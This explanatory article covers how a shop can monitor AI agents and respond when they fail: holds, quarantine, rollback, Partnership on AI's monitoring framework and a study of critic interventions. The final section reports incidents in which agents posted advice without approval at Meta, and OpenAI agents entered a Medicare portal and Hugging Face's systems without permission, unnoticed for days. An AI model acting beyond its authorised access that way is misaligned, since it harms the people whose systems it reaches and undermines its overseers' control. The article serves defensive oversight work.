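The responses below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive, and a shop may need several of them for one error.

The agent can retry after receiving the reason for the failure, for example that the ledger contains no payment for order 1043. The retry should include the original request number so that the refund system can detect a repeat and avoid paying twice. Not every refund system does this, so the shop should test it before relying on it.

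The system can hold the action. The refund then waits in the batch or in a separate queue until somebody releases or cancels it. A short hold does little harm, but it may be a problem for a customer who needs the money today.

*One option is to quarantine the output and everything derived from it.* In the earlier example, software would mark the false refund note so that agents can no longer read it. It would then find and mark every record that lists the note as an input, and repeat the search from those records until it finds nothing new. This would catch the closed case and the second note. Without links between records, the shop has to quarantine everything its agents have written about the customer since the false note, including correct entries.

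A *circuit breaker* blocks every call of one kind, not just the suspicious ones. The shop might stop all refunds when its CUSUM score reaches the threshold, let a single refund through after a pause, and resume normal service if the money arrives. In the earlier CUSUM example, stopping refunds for an hour during the fault would block about 16 that would have passed the check and 4 that would have failed it.

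In a *rollback*, software restores the records to their earlier values. Restoring last night's copy of the whole database would also erase everyone else's work since then, so the shop needs to reverse only the agent's changes. Even that can go wrong if a colleague has since edited the same record.

Once an effect has left the shop's systems, the shop can only try to *compensate* for it with a new action. If the agent paid $245 instead of $24.50, the shop can ask for the extra $220.50 back, but the customer may have spent it. The shop can send a new payment to replace the refund that never arrived, but it must first cancel the original request in case it is still queued. A compensating payment can fail like any other, so it needs its own gate and read-back.

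*Handing over to a person* usually costs the most per case, but a person can deal with situations the policy doesn't cover, such as a customer who has already borrowed money because her refund was late.

Each response depends on records that the shop must start keeping before anything goes wrong.

| Response | What the shop must have recorded | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The request number and the expected change | An earlier attempt that took effect unnoticed |
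| Hold | Each pending action and its release time | The delay to a valid action |
| Quarantine | The inputs used for each record | Decisions people made after reading the record |
| Circuit breaker | Recent check results for each tool | Calls that have already gone through |
| Rollback | The old value of each changed record, and which run changed it | Emails, payments and disclosures outside the database |
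| Compensation | The payment number, the recipient and the amount actually paid | Losses in the meantime, such as an overdraft fee |
| Handover | The complaint and the evidence behind the alarm | Whatever happened while the case waited |

Partnership on AI found that agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need, so a company may discover after a failure that it can neither quarantine nor roll back. Some effects can't be undone at all, such as a customer reading an email or the deletion of a file that had no copy.

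### Deciding where fast detection is worth the cost

Few companies can afford to check everything within minutes. A framework that helps them choose is Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which came out in September 2025 and has 13 authors from universities, companies and civil society. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. The framework warns that such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. It bases the amount of monitoring on three factors:

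- **Stakes**, or how serious a failure could be. Handling sensitive financial data is high-stakes, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes.
- **Reversibility**, or how easily somebody can correct the action. The framework counts payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- **Affordances**, or what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps memories between sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed procedure.

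Partnership on AI also recommends running checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches every problem.

The next table applies the three factors to the shop. The ratings are judgements, because the framework gives examples rather than a formula.

| Step | Stakes | Reversibility | Affordances | Suitable monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the amount owed | Low until somebody pays it | Reversible | Fixed tools | Compare with the order table before the refund |
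| Send the refund | High | Irreversible once the bank has it | Fixed tool | Gate, automatic hold and read-back |
| Tell the customer that the refund has gone through | High, because a false statement can create legal liability | Irreversible | Fixed tool | Compare with the ledger before sending |
| Write a note in her file | Apparently low | Reversible at first | Persistent memory | Check before storing, and link to the source |
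| Summarise the week's complaints for a meeting | Low | Reversible | Fixed tools | Check a sample |

The note is the hardest to classify. It is a short summary that the shop can easily correct on the first day, but it stays in memory, where other agents may rely on it. The shop should therefore check it more carefully than the meeting summary.

The framework's main weakness for this purpose is that it mostly treats reversibility as a fixed property of an action. A refund that waits in a batch for 30 minutes is easy to cancel during that time and difficult to recover afterwards. The shop can therefore make a payment more reversible by delaying it. It might send refunds under $50 immediately and hold larger ones for an hour, which would give a person time to respond to an alarm.

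Srikumar, who also worked on the framework, and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that are "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27 to 65 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. They also argue that restricting what agents can do cannot replace monitoring them, because restrictions work only for failures somebody predicted. The shop needs both, since a $100 limit on refunds would stop the mistaken $245 refund on its own but would let the agent refund $98 on an order worth $9.80.

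### Does acting on an alarm improve the result?

Stopping an agent mid-task can make the result worse, even if the detector is usually right. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Intervention Paradox* by running the same agents with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts during a run whether the agent will fail. They trained the critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from tasks it had not seen.

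The agents used three models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. Their tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HotPotQA, with 100 questions that require facts from several documents;
- GAIA, with 30 tasks for a general assistant;
- ALFWorld, with 202 household tasks in a simulated home.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60 percent, the software either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with probabilities adjusted for overconfidence, which gave four versions.

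| Benchmark | Agent's model | Tasks completed without the critic | With the critic, worst to best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
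| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on both. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where it still failed nearly every task. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 and call this gain "directional evidence", but it was the best of 12 combinations on that benchmark, so it could easily be partly luck.

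Whether an intervention helps depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d).

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, the estimates for Qwen were r = 12 percent and d = 56 percent. The intervention should therefore help only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 82 percent of the time. It failed on about 89 percent of the pilot tasks, so the expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

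The full test also showed a gain, but a smaller one than the pilot had predicted. The agent failed 94 percent of the full set, and at that failure rate the same r and d would give a gain of about 8 points. The prediction may have been off partly because the agent succeeded on only about five tasks in each pilot run, too few to estimate d precisely.

### How an accurate detector can do harm

Suppose the shop's agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks. A detector flags 90 percent of the runs that are going to fail and 10 percent of the others, so it is right about 90 percent of all runs. If an interruption rescues 15 percent of the flagged failures but ruins 60 percent of the flagged successes, then

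- runs rescued: 200 × 0.90 × 0.15 = 27
- runs ruined: 800 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 48

and the agent now completes 779 tasks instead of 800. The detector raised more than twice as many true alarms as false ones, but the agent seldom made good use of the true ones.

On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues traced all the losses to interruptions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. After an interruption, the agent often abandoned its correct answer and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered more alarms until the agent had used up its three interventions.

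The paper concludes that the critic's accuracy matters less than how well the agent copes with being corrected. Several results support this. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 51 percent of the time when the critic chose when to interrupt it, and 49 percent when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the original, which had 0.6 billion. Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points.

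But the perfect critic's result shows that false alarms caused the damage. Without them, MiniMax's success rate would have risen from 64 to 68 percent instead of falling to 38.5 percent or lower. That fall means at least 40 percent of the runs that would have succeeded ended in failure. The AUROC of 0.94 comes from only 21 test tasks and combines early and late steps, so the critic may have been much less accurate at the first two steps, where its mistakes did the most harm.

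Chance may also explain some of the rescued and ruined runs, because the same agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time. Choosing the better of two complete runs, with a perfect judge, would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points on HotPotQA, more than perfectly timed interruptions. A shop can choose between two drafts of an email this way, but not between two refunds, because it would already have paid both.

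More detailed warnings didn't solve the problem either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the likely mistake, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, still below its 57.0 percent without a critic. MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. The explanations could be wrong because they came from the run itself, not from an outside record.

Even an accurate reason for a failed check helps only if the agent can act on it. The JevAct gate's reasons usually improved results, but automatic retries didn't help the robot that couldn't correct its grip. No experiment here compares reasons drawn from records with a critic's general warnings on the same agents.

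A hold may avoid much of this harm because it delays the payment while the agent finishes its work, and a person can then review the result. Vasudev and colleagues didn't test holds. They recommend avoiding interruptions in the first two steps, which makes sense when the critic's verdict is a guess. It would be a bad rule for a gate that has checked the order table and found that the payment amount is wrong, especially if the payment is the agent's second action.

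The paper also recommends piloting an intervention on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without it, before deployment. This is good advice, though a small pilot is better at finding serious harm than modest benefits. If an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks, 50 tasks contain about 10 failures, and an intervention that rescues 12 percent of those would save about one. The experiment used one agent framework and none of the leading models, so a team with a newer model should measure its own rates.

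### How long real failures went unnoticed

The three incidents below became public in 2026. In the Meta case, an agent gave an employee inaccurate technical advice, and in the other two, OpenAI's agents entered systems without permission.

| Incident | Start | When somebody noticed | Time unnoticed | Evidence that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure inside Meta | March 2026 | Within about two hours | At most about two hours | Unclear |
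| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August | Up to 55 days | A review of old training and evaluation runs |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, as noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | At most about two and a half days | Related signals in security logs |
| The same intrusion, as traced by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | An internal alert, then a reply from Hugging Face |

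At Meta, an agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee followed it. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, employees without authorisation could then reach sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. The Information, which first reported the case, quoted a Meta spokesperson saying "no user data was mishandled". Somebody may have noticed the problem before the two hours were up.

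The Medicare portal holds statistics on Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the agent's access to the portal while reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. The government's systems hadn't detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why.

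After recording the access, OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, nearly three months after the access.

Handing a case to a person in an emergency works only if someone is monitoring the address it is sent to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

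Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, found the intrusion into its systems itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face used language models to sort through its security data and detected the intrusion by connecting separate signals. The agents were active in its systems for about two and a half days, according to the corrected timeline described in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and the company cut off their access on 13 July.

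OpenAI took longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes an internal alert on 19 July about unusual "identity-related API call activity". The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

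None of these cases tested the checks described here, so they don't show whether a gate, a read-back or a comparison with a system of record would have caught the failures sooner. They also include only failures that somebody noticed and made public, so they can't show how long a typical failure lasts.
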